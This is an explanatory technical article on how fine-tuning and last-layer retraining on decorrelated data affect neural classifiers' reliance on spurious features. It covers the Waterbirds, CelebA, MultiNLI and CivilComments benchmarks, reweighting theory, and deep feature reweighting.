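# How fine-tuning on decorrelated data changes neural networks' reliance on spurious features

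## Shortcuts, decorrelated data and how reliance is measured

A neural network classifier learns to predict labels from examples, and it can rely on any property of the input that correlates with the label in those examples, even one unrelated to the task. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) mentions networks for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens instead of signs of the disease. A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is a property like these tokens that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *core feature*, such as the state of the lungs, does determine the label and stays predictive when the shortcut does not.

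One possible remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further, on *decorrelated* data. In such data, the shortcut is present and varies from example to example but carries no information about the label. How much this changes the network's reliance on the shortcut is partly an empirical question, but the answer also depends on what "reliance" and "decorrelated" mean, and papers in this area use both terms loosely.

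Most of the founding experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used ResNets for images and BERT models for text. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) still used ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, on four benchmarks that had been standard for years.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is the best known of the four. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting each one onto a new background of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds, so the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut.

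A *group* consists of all examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four.

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

In the training set, 3,498 of the 3,682 landbirds are on land and 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds are on water, which is 95% of each class (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024, *The Group Robustness is in the Details*). (Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training counts in an order that does not match their own group labels; read literally, their text puts 3,498 waterbirds on water.) A rule that predicted the label from the background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right and the other 240 wrong. Those 240 make up the two *minority groups*, the groups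 that are rare in training and in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

A land background predicts the type of bird more reliably than a water background does, because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. In the dataset, 98.4% of images with a land background show a landbird, while only 85.2% of images with a water background show a waterbird.

*Standard training*, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the network weights that minimise the average loss over the training set, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), with no correction for groups. The 240 images with mismatched backgrounds, out of 4,795, contribute only about 5% of the terms in that average, so a network can greatly reduce its loss using the background alone. To detect this reliance, Sagawa and colleagues measured *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any group. They took a ResNet-50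 already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds with ERM. On the test set, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. It scored 100% on every group of training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the rare training examples, but that fit did not carry over to new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. They then computed average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the *training* set. About 95% of the weight therefore goes to images whose background correctly indicates the class, so a model that stops using the background can lose average accuracy without getting any worse at recognising birds.

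Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds also varies widely under standard training. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% by training for 300 epochs (passes through the data), 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights, and 6.7% by stopping after one epoch. Kirichenko and colleagues, who trained for 100 epochs on randomly cropped and flipped images, got 74.9%. Average accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 98.1% in all four cases. A 20-point improvement in worst-group accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. Some Waterbirds labels are also wrong, so even a classifier that identified every bird correctly would score below 100%. LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues both note these errors but kept the labels unchanged so that results would stay comparable.

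### The other three benchmarks

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits with 162,770 training images. The label is hair colour (blond or not) and the shortcut is gender. Blond men are the only small group, with 1,387 images, because men and women are about equally common among people who are not blond.

MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The shortcut is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence. Contradictions make up 76% of the pairs with such a word and 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest of the six groups formed by label and negation is entailment with negation, which has 1,521 pairs.

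CivilComments contains about 450,000 online comments, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The shortcut is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a gender or a religion. The correlation is much weaker than in Waterbirds. About 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that don't.

CivilComments scores should be compared with care because researchers compute them in two ways. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that supplies the usual split of the data, pairs each of eight identities with each of the two labels. The resulting 16 groups overlap, because one comment can mention several identities, and they leave out comments that mention none. Hill and colleagues, like many others, use a single feature that records whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities, which gives four groups that do not overlap and cover every comment.

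The 16-group and four-group scores are not interchangeable. A model that fails only on comments about one religion can score badly on 16 groups but acceptably on four, because the four-group scheme pools those comments with comments about other identities. Missing toxic comments that mention no identity lowers only the four-group score. It is also unclear which scheme some papers used. Kirichenko and colleagues write that they report the worst of 16 groups, but LaBonte and colleagues and Hill and colleagues both list that paper among those using the four-group scheme.

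These datasets may not measure what they are supposed to. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) proposes three conditions for a valid benchmark: standard training should leave a gap between groups, different correction methods should reach different worst-group accuracies, and methods that do well on the benchmark should also do well on others of its kind. It reports that some benchmarks don't meet these conditions. Even a large gain on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence about shortcuts in general.

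### What "clean" or "balanced" data can mean

Authors apply words like "clean" and "balanced" to at least three kinds of retraining data, which put different pressures on a network.

*Group-balanced* data contain the same number of examples from every group. To make them, researchers keep all of the smallest group and randomly draw the same number of examples from each of the others. This doesn't change any images, so it works on photographs that can't be edited convincingly, but the size of the smallest group limits the amount of data. In the Waterbirds validation set, the smallest of the four groups has 133 images, so a balanced set has at most 532.

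*Shortcut-randomised* data are instead made by editing. The Mixed-Rand images in *Noise or Signal* (2020), a study of how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds, place each object on a randomly chosen background. Every image remains usable, but the cutting and pasting may leave artefacts.

*Shortcut-removed*, or *cue-free*, data no longer contain the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues made a version of Waterbirds in which every bird appears on the same plain grey background.

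Group-balanced and shortcut-randomised data are both decorrelated, and decorrelation does not require equal group sizes. The Waterbirds test set has more than three times as many landbirds as waterbirds, but waterbirds make up 22% of the images on each background, so the background gives no information about the type of bird. Cue-free data leave out the shortcut, which can leave the network's reliance on it unchanged. If the background is always grey, for example, no training example penalises the network for the weight it gives to water or forest.

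Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them all on ordinary Waterbirds images, with backgrounds in place. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% after training on data in which half the birds of each kind had the mismatched background, 75.2% after training on grey backgrounds, and 73.8% after training on data with the usual 95% correlation. Repeated runs of standard training in the same paper vary by about 2.4 points, so the grey backgrounds brought no clear benefit over leaving the correlation in. The experiment is only indirect evidence about retraining, because the networks started from ImageNet weights and not from a network that had already learned the Waterbirds shortcut. It is still enough to show that removing the background and making it uninformative are different interventions.

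The "balanced" training set in that comparison is an example of this loose vocabulary. The team replaced backgrounds in as few images as possible until the correlation reached 50%, which decorrelated the data but left far more landbirds than waterbirds. *Class-balanced* data have equal numbers of examples for each label but need not be decorrelated. A class-balanced sample of CelebA would have as many blond as non-blond faces, but about 94% of the blond ones would still be women.

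### Two meanings of "reweighting"

The word "reweighting" causes similar trouble. In one sense it applies to examples. *Example weighting* makes some training examples count more in the loss: instead of the plain average, training minimises the average of w_g · ℓ(f(x), y), where w_g depends on the group. A common choice, which Sagawa and colleagues tested, is the inverse of the group's frequency. On Waterbirds each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. (In practice they drew examples from the four groups with equal probability, which has the same effect on average.)

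In its other sense, reweighting applies to features. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each label as a weighted sum, Σ wⱼhⱼ(x), of the features h₁(x), h₂(x), … computed by the earlier layers. *Last-layer retraining* freezes the earlier layers, discards the weights wⱼ and fits new ones on held-out data, which the network has not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues introduced *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which is last-layer retraining on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It brought worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.9%. DFR changes how much each feature contributes to the score, without giving any example a special weight in the loss.

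The literature does not use names consistently with this distinction. Kirichenko and colleagues call their balanced held-out set the "reweighting dataset". According to LaBonte and colleagues, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi and others, 2022) uses "reweighting" to mean drawing more often from the smaller classes. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR) retrains the last layer, as its name suggests, but it uses held-out data with the original imbalance and gets its effect by weighting examples. Each example's weight is proportional to β_y · exp(−γp̂), where p̂ is the probability the original network gave to the correct label, β_y corrects for class size and γ sets how steeply the weight falls as p̂ rises. The examples that count most are therefore those the original network got wrong, which on these benchmarks come disproportionately from minority groups.

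### Three questions about reliance

A correction can be said to have "worked" if the model predicts well on minority groups, if its predictions no longer respond to the shortcut, or if the network no longer encodes the shortcut internally. Each outcome has to be measured separately, because a good result on one does not establish the others.

Worst-group accuracy answers only the question about minority groups. Kirichenko and colleagues found a regularity in their Waterbirds networks that helps to show why. The score a network gives to a full image is close to the sum of the score it gives to the bird alone and the score it gives to the background alone:

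score(image) ≈ score(bird) + score

A classifier mislabels a waterbird on land when the background contributes more to its score than the bird does. Fine-tuning can correct the error by shrinking the background's contribution or by enlarging the bird's, and either change raises worst-group accuracy. If only the bird's contribution grows, changing the background still shifts the score as much as before, and it can still change the predicted label when the bird is small or half hidden. Worst-group accuracy can also overstate reliance on the background, since a model that ignored backgrounds entirely might still do badly on waterbirds if it had seen few of them.

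Strictly defined, *reliance* is how much a model's predictions change when only the spurious feature changes. Measuring it requires a *counterfactual test set*, in which one feature is changed and everything else stays the same. *Noise or Signal* approximates this with its "BG-gap", which is accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class minus accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. Both sets involve pasting, so pasting artefacts should largely cancel out. Across the classifiers it compares, the gap ranges from 6.0 to 22.0 points and does not simply track accuracy. One classifier scores 76.3% on random backgrounds and has a gap of 6.0 points, while another scores 75.6% and has a gap of 14.3 points. Accuracy on random backgrounds alone would miss this difference in how much the two classifiers gain when the background matches the object.

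The gap between two accuracies measures only the net change in correct answers. If a new background turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, the changes offset each other, so counting how many individual predictions change is a stricter test. Results also depend on whether the test set removes the shortcut or randomises it. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022), which plants an artificial box in small images as a cue to the label, evaluates networks with the cue in place, without it and with its position randomised. Testing only with the shortcut removed can understate a network's reliance on it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on Waterbirds with no minority examples. It could recognise the birds but followed the background when there was one, so its worst-group accuracy was 94% on birds against plain grey and 38.4% on ordinary test images.

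Counterfactual tests are easiest on images that researchers built themselves. Sagawa and colleagues could make more images of landbirds on water, but not more photos of blond men for CelebA. This is probably one reason so much of the literature reports only worst-group accuracy.

To find out whether a network still encodes the shortcut, researchers train a *probe*. They freeze the network, extract its features for a set of images, and fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to predict the background from those features. If the probe succeeds on new images, the features encode the background. Kirichenko and colleagues used a probe to test for the core feature instead. Their images had an easy handwritten digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, but the top digit matched it perfectly in training. Networks trained on these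 data had a worst-group accuracy of 0%, yet when the bottom half was also a handwritten digit, a logistic regression on the frozen features could predict the correct label with about 99% accuracy.

The baseline for that number is high, however. A probe reached 92.5% accuracy on the same problem using features from a network trained only on the top halves, so most of what a probe finds may have little to do with what the network learned about the feature in question. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe can read. Last-layer retraining (DFR), for example, freezes every layer below the last, so a probe on those layers gives exactly the same result before and after the correction. A rise in worst-group accuracy from DFR therefore cannot by itself be evidence that the network has lost the shortcut.

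## Theory: what a classifier should do, and what training makes it do, when the correlation disappears

Worst-group accuracy does not always track reliance on the spurious feature, even in a model with two inputs, which is small enough to solve exactly. This model also shows the best that retraining on decorrelated data should achieve. Real networks can fall short of that for at least two reasons. They have enough parameters to memorise the examples that contradict the shortcut, and they may never have learned the core feature.

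### A worked example with two features

This example is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from a published paper. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core feature c and a shortcut s also take the values +1 and −1. They match the label with probability 0.90 and 0.95 respectively, independently of each other given the label. (The core feature falls short of 100% because real ones are noisy: a bird may be half hidden.)

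Logistic regression computes a score, w_c·c + w_s·s, and predicts its sign. By Bayes' rule, the optimal weights are the log-odds that each feature is right:

w_c = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and w_s = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

Since 2.94 is larger than 2.20, s determines the prediction whenever the two features disagree. The model is therefore right exactly when the shortcut matches the label, which gives an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The core feature has three quarters of the shortcut's weight, but it only affects confidence. The model assigns a probability of 99.4% to its prediction when the features agree and 68% when they disagree.

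No classifier can beat 95% on this distribution, so training has not failed here. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which reducing reliance on the spurious part of the input can worsen test performance on the training distribution. It measures reliance as the covariance between the correct label and the model's output when the input keeps its spurious part but its core part is replaced with an unrelated one.

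On fully decorrelated data, s matches the label half the time, so its optimal weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The weight on c stays at 2.20. Accuracy is now 90% in every group, so average accuracy on the original distribution falls from 95% to 90%.

Retraining data may also be only partly decorrelated. If a fraction f of the examples is decorrelated and the rest keep the original correlation, s matches the label with probability 0.95 − 0.45f. The optimal weight on c is 2.20 in every row below.

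| Decorrelated share f | s matches label | Optimal weight on s | Accuracy where s misleads | Accuracy on original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 0% | 95% |
| 20% | 86% | 1.82 | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Once f exceeds 1/9, where s is right only 90% of the time, the classifier follows the core feature when the two conflict. Worst-group accuracy jumps from 0% to 90% at that point and doesn't change as f rises further, while the weight on s declines smoothly and reaches zero only when all the data are decorrelated. At f = 50%, changing s alone still lowers the predicted probability of the correct label from 96% to 77% for an example whose core feature is right. That doesn't change the predicted label in this model, but it could in a model with more features or with a core feature that varies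 in strength.

Stopping early has a similar effect. Suppose gradient descent starts from the original weights, 2.20 on c and 2.94 on s, and trains on fully decorrelated data in small steps. At first the weight on c rises and the weight on s falls, and they cross at about 2.5. Worst-group accuracy jumps to 90% when they cross, although the weight on s has fallen by only about 15%.

Retraining on cue-free data changes nothing in this example. If s is 0 in every retraining example, the gradient for w_s, which is proportional to s, is also 0, and the weight stays at 2.94. The weight on c is already optimal for predicting from c alone, so it doesn't move either. When the shortcut returns at test time, the model's predictions still match s whenever s and c conflict. This result doesn't carry over exactly to real networks, because a grey background doesn't set a single input to zero and the same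 weights serve many features.

### Why example weights can stop mattering

In the two-feature model, weighting the examples works as well as new data. If each group counts equally in the loss, the shortcut carries no information in the weighted data, and the model's optimal weights are again 2.20 and 0. Weighting works here because both features point to the wrong label in 0.5% of examples, so the model cannot fit every example and has to trade some errors against others. The example weights determine how much each error adds to the loss.

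A large network may not face this trade-off. For example, the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly. Data are *separable* for a given kind of model if some setting of its parameters classifies every example correctly.

A linear classifier with weight vector w has a *margin* of y(w·x) on an example x with label y, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once w classifies every training example correctly, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so w grows without limit and only its direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that gradient descent turns w towards the *maximum-margin classifier*, the direction that makes the smallest training margin as large as possible for a w of fixed length.

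Example weights have no influence on that direction. For a large margin m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by an example weight q gives

q · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln q))

Weighting an example by q is thus equivalent to subtracting ln q from its margin. A waterbird on land that counts 62 times as much as a landbird on land has its margin reduced by ln 62, or about 4.1. This reduction matters while margins are small, but becomes negligible as they grow into the hundreds.

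Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share of test images that the network labelled "dog" no longer varied with the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% agreement among runs that differed only in random seed. The comparison is slightly uneven because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine runs. The experiment weighted classes rather than groups, but the argument about margins applies to both.

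The exceptions in the experiment mostly fit the theory. The argument depends on the network's weights growing without limit. An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, prevents that growth, and it restored some of the effect of example weighting. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but doesn't penalise large weights, did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, restored some of it in a ResNet, but Byrd and Lipton could not say exactly why.

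The maximum-margin result describes the limit of indefinite training, but ordinary fine-tuning may stop while example weights still have a large effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to detect paraphrases, the predictions of the models with the heaviest example weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Later experiments on the standard benchmarks found that the gains from upweighting collapsed as training continued.

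Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained the fading that Byrd and Lipton observed. They showed that it also occurs in nonlinear networks under certain separability assumptions. Their analysis extends to importance weights that are optimised during training.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers a broader class of methods that reweight training examples, with weights that may change at every step. These include group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which repeatedly raises the weight of the groups with the highest loss. The paper's simplest theorem applies to linear models trained with squared loss, when there are more parameters than training examples and the inputs are linearly independent. If the training error goes to zero, the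 model converges to the same solution whatever weights the examples were given.

Each gradient step on a linear model adds a combination of the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ to the parameters, and the example weights affect only the proportions. The total change therefore lies in the n-dimensional space that these inputs span. Only one change in that space fits all n labels, so every weighting that reaches zero error must produce the same final model. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to sufficiently wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. The predictions of the weighted and unweighted networks converge as width increases, provided that the example weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to lower training performance noticeably.

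Their theorem compares models that start from the same point, which has a consequence for fine-tuning that the paper does not discuss. Training a linear model never changes the part of its initial parameter vector that is perpendicular to every training input, so a model that starts out relying on a shortcut keeps that part of its old weights. If s is set to 0 in every retraining example, the whole s axis is perpendicular to the data, and the weight on s does not change at all. Decorrelated examples can change that weight, but a few hundred of them leave the weights unchanged in most directions of a space with several thousand features. Last-layer retraining avoids this problem by discarding the old final weights.

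### Why removing examples is different

Even if the solution depends only on the location of the training examples, removing some of them can change it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* why removing examples can help minority groups when weighting those groups more heavily does not.

Their linear model has one core input, one spurious input and N noise inputs. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. The model can then memorise a single example by adding weight along its noise vector, which corrects the prediction on that example and has almost no effect on any other. Each memorised example makes the weight vector longer. This is a disadvantage because the maximum-margin classifier has the same direction as the shortest weight vector that gives every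 example a margin of at least 1.

A classifier that uses the shortcut only has to memorise the minority examples, so the squared length of its weight vector is at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of those examples. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise the examples in which that feature is too noisy, which are a fixed fraction of the training set. Using the shortcut therefore requires less memorisation if the minority is small enough and the shortcut is clean enough.

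Worst-group error is then provably at least 2/3, with high probability, for large enough N. Without the noise inputs, group-weighted training can bring it below 1/4 in a comparable setting. However, the theorem requires an extreme imbalance of at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, compared with about 19 to 1 in Waterbirds. It also requires at least 100 minority examples, so the training set must have more than 200,000 examples.

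Simulations and experiments support the argument at more ordinary ratios. Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, and used group weights to train models of different sizes. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, from a model too small to fit all the data, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the majority and minority groups were the same size, large models had lower worst-group error than small ones. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 trained with group weights had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while versions wide enough to fit all the training data exceeded 60%.

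Suppose the model in the two-feature example also has enough noise inputs to memorise any example. The shortcut contradicts 5% of the labels and the core feature contradicts 10%, so a model that uses the shortcut has to memorise half as many examples. Weighting does not change these percentages, but removing majority examples until all the groups are the same size does. The shortcut then contradicts 50% of the labels, while the core feature still contradicts 10%. Counting memorised examples is only a rough guide, since the best solution may combine both features, but it gets the direction of the effect right.

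Removing examples to balance the groups worked well in their experiments. A large ResNet-10 trained on a group-balanced 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The narrow network trained on all the data with group weights had a similar average error (11.3%), but its worst-group error was about ten points higher. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class changed a network's predictions when weighting the loss did not. Hill and colleagues later tested whether the maximum-margin account explains the success of last-layer retraining, a separate question from whether the theorems are right.

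Changing the loss function is another way out. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the disappearance of example weights to losses with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and proposes losses with a polynomial tail. If the loss falls as 1/m^α for large margins, then weighting an example by q gives

q / m^α = 1 / (m / q^(1/α))^α

Weighting an example now has the effect of dividing its margin by a fixed factor, rather than subtracting a fixed amount as it did under the logistic loss. With α = 1, an example with weight 62 has the same loss as an example with weight 1 and 1/62 of the margin, however large the margins become. Example weights can therefore influence the final classifier even when the model fits all its training data.

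This is consistent with Zhai and colleagues' theorem for linear models, which uses squared loss. They also name new loss functions as a possible solution. But the result narrows the claim that weighting is useless for large networks, because that claim depends on the loss, how long training lasts and whether the network fits all the training data.

### Does the network learn the core feature?

In the models so far, the core feature is one of the inputs. An image network has to learn it from pixels, and a shortcut could prevent that. Last-layer retraining would then have no core feature to reweight, and full fine-tuning would have to learn the feature from scratch. Three papers from 2026 are relevant to this possibility, though they differ greatly in how much they establish.

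#### A linear shortcut and an XOR signal

The strongest result is a proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match (the "exclusive or", or XOR, function), so neither number predicts it alone. The third number, x₃, is a shortcut that equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The network can use x₃ directly, but it has to combine x₁ and x₂ to get the core feature.

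The network has two layers with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers from small random weights on the logistic loss, using fresh examples at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. The proof therefore describes a different cause of shortcut reliance from the one in the maximum-margin theory.

The main theorem requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. With suitable settings for width, learning rate, initial weights and batch size, accuracy then tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

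In the proof, both the shortcut and the XOR feature grow geometrically at first, but the shortcut starts out larger by a factor of roughly √d. Soon the network classifies the majority examples correctly, and with growing confidence, using x₃ alone. An example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the majority examples nearly stop helping the network learn XOR. The minority examples still produce large gradients, but there are too few of them to compensate.

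The theorem does not cover a constant λ, such as the 5% in Waterbirds. The same equations suggest that with a constant λ, the shortcut would stop growing when the average margin reaches ln((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.05 this is 2.94, the optimal weight on s in the two-feature example. In simulations with d = 100, XOR eventually overtook the shortcut when λ was large enough. Some neurons came to encode XOR, the core feature, while others kept encoding the shortcut, x₃.

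LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a time at which XOR overtakes the shortcut, but only for an idealised single neuron. In that model, the XOR feature grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)·ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate peaks at a λ a little below 0.2 and falls to zero as λ approaches 1/2, the value for decorrelated data. The formula implies that the neuron cannot learn XOR when the shortcut is useless, although networks do learn it then. The idealisation ties the neuron's output weight to its shortcut weight, so both vanish together. The formula therefore cannot predict how quickly retraining on decorrelated data would work.

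The theorem implies that if the shortcut predicted the label almost perfectly in the original training data, the layers below the last may contain hardly any trace of the core feature, in which case retraining the last layer cannot supply it. With a weaker correlation, last-layer retraining could use the separate groups of neurons seen in the simulations. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that DFR works by giving more weight to the neurons that encode the core feature, but this is an interpretation of the simulations, not a theorem.

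The proof also starts from random weights, whereas the networks usually used on Waterbirds are pretrained on ImageNet and can already recognise many features of birds. In practice, a strong shortcut does not always suppress the core feature. In the two-digit experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, a probe could still decode the core digit despite a perfect shortcut, although the probe's high baseline weakens this evidence.

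#### Shortcuts as the fastest-learned patterns

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study a simpler model but ask what remains of the preference for shortcuts after training has converged. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that a very wide network learns independently of each other. With squared loss, the error along a pattern with eigenvalue k shrinks as e^(−ηkt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

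The theory assumes a linear network and data in Gaussian clusters, with most of the data in clusters that share the shortcut. Under these assumptions, directions associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. The network therefore learns the shortcut faster than the core feature. This difference in speed alone would not matter if the network eventually learned the core feature just as well.

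The second result is that it does not fully catch up. For clusters with perpendicular centres, the size of the final weight on the direction of a cluster is

πr / (V + πr²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, r is the distance of its centre from the origin and V is the average variance within clusters. With r = 1 and V = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. If V is only 0.001, the two weights are 0.998 and 0.98. The imbalance in the data thus has a lasting effect only when examples within a cluster vary.

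Some researchers have penalised large outputs to reduce reliance on shortcuts, because the penalty stops margins from growing. As the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those from squared loss, which still favours the larger clusters. Lim and colleagues conclude that the maximum-margin bias is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

The formula is encouraging for retraining, because four clusters with 25% of the data each would all get a weight of 0.71, whether the balance comes from adding new data, removing examples or weighting them. This seems to conflict with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, which also covers linear models with squared loss, but the two results assume different amounts of data. Zhai and colleagues assume fewer examples than parameters, so the model fits every label exactly, while Lim and colleagues assume practically unlimited, varying examples,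 which a linear model cannot fit exactly. Whether weighting the retraining examples helps should therefore depend on whether the retrained part of the network can fit them all.

The evidence from larger networks is suggestive at best. In a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, "shortcut labels" aligned more closely with the top eigenfunctions than the true labels did. But Lim and colleagues chose these labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, so the test partly presupposes that the network prefers them. They also acknowledge that when cluster centres lie at different distances from the origin, how quickly a network learns a feature may not match the feature's final influence.

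#### Weight decay and norm hierarchies

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make a more ambitious claim: that weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, can eventually move a network from a shortcut to the core feature without any change in the data. They assume that the training data allow both a shortcut solution and a "structured" one, that the network reaches the shortcut first, and that shortcut solutions have a larger squared norm (the sum of the squared weights). If the minimum for the shortcut is V_sc and a structured solution exists with at most V_st, the predicted delay is proportional to

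(1/γ) · ln(V_sc/V_st)

where γ is the rate at which the norm shrinks. For plain gradient descent, γ is the learning rate times the strength of the weight decay.

Most of the argument depends on the assumption about norms, which the preprint states inconsistently. Its formal definition gives the shortcut the larger norm, but its explanation of why the network finds the shortcut first and its later discussion of language models both rely on the shortcut having the smaller norm. The theory of Sagawa and colleagues also gives the shortcut the smaller norm when minority examples are rare. If the shortcut has the smaller norm, weight decay would favour it. A shrinking norm also doesn't prove that a network has found the core feature. One ResNet-18 variant in the preprint lost 67% of its squared norm from its peak but reached only 50.5% accuracy on images without the shortcut, while another variant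 whose norm shrank about as much reached 78.1%.

The experiments give the theory little support. On CIFAR-10 images with coloured borders as the shortcut, the predicted inverse relation between delay and weight decay did not appear. In the main sweep, accuracy on images without borders was highest under the weakest weight decay, at 58–69%, compared with 55–58% in the intermediate range where the theory predicts the transition. A ResNet-18, however, did best at an intermediate setting. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between about 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong count this as consistent with their framework because Waterbirds lacks a clean separation of norms, but the theory is then of little use on the standard benchmark.

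Weight decay shrinks the shortcut's weight predictably in the cue-free version of the two-feature example. The weight on the shortcut, s, receives no gradient from the loss, so each step multiplies it by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. The loss keeps the weight on c close to 2.20. With a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.0001, the settings Lim and colleagues used for their ResNet-18, the weight on s would take about 2.9 million steps to fall from 2.94 to below 2.20.

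## Benchmark experiments: retraining the last layer on balanced groups

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, so it can only work if the frozen layers already compute features that distinguish the labels when the shortcut does not. It does not rely on weight decay to shrink the shortcut's weight. DFR can therefore be used both to correct a network's reliance on the shortcut and to test whether standard training has learned those other features.

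### How DFR works

Kirichenko and colleagues carry out DFR in five steps.

1. Train the whole network on the original, imbalanced training set with standard training (ERM). This step needs no group labels. The network is an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and a pretrained BERT for MultiNLI and CivilComments.
2. Freeze every layer below the last and record the features these layers compute for each validation example. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features per image.
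3. Draw a random group-balanced subset of the validation data. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on these data.
4. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression with an L1 penalty. With two labels, this means choosing the weights w and the intercept b that minimise (1/n) Σ ln(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·h(xᵢ) + b))) + λ Σ |wⱼ|.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

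The only setting to tune is λ, the strength of the penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the layer on half of the validation data, choose the λ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit the layer on all the validation data.

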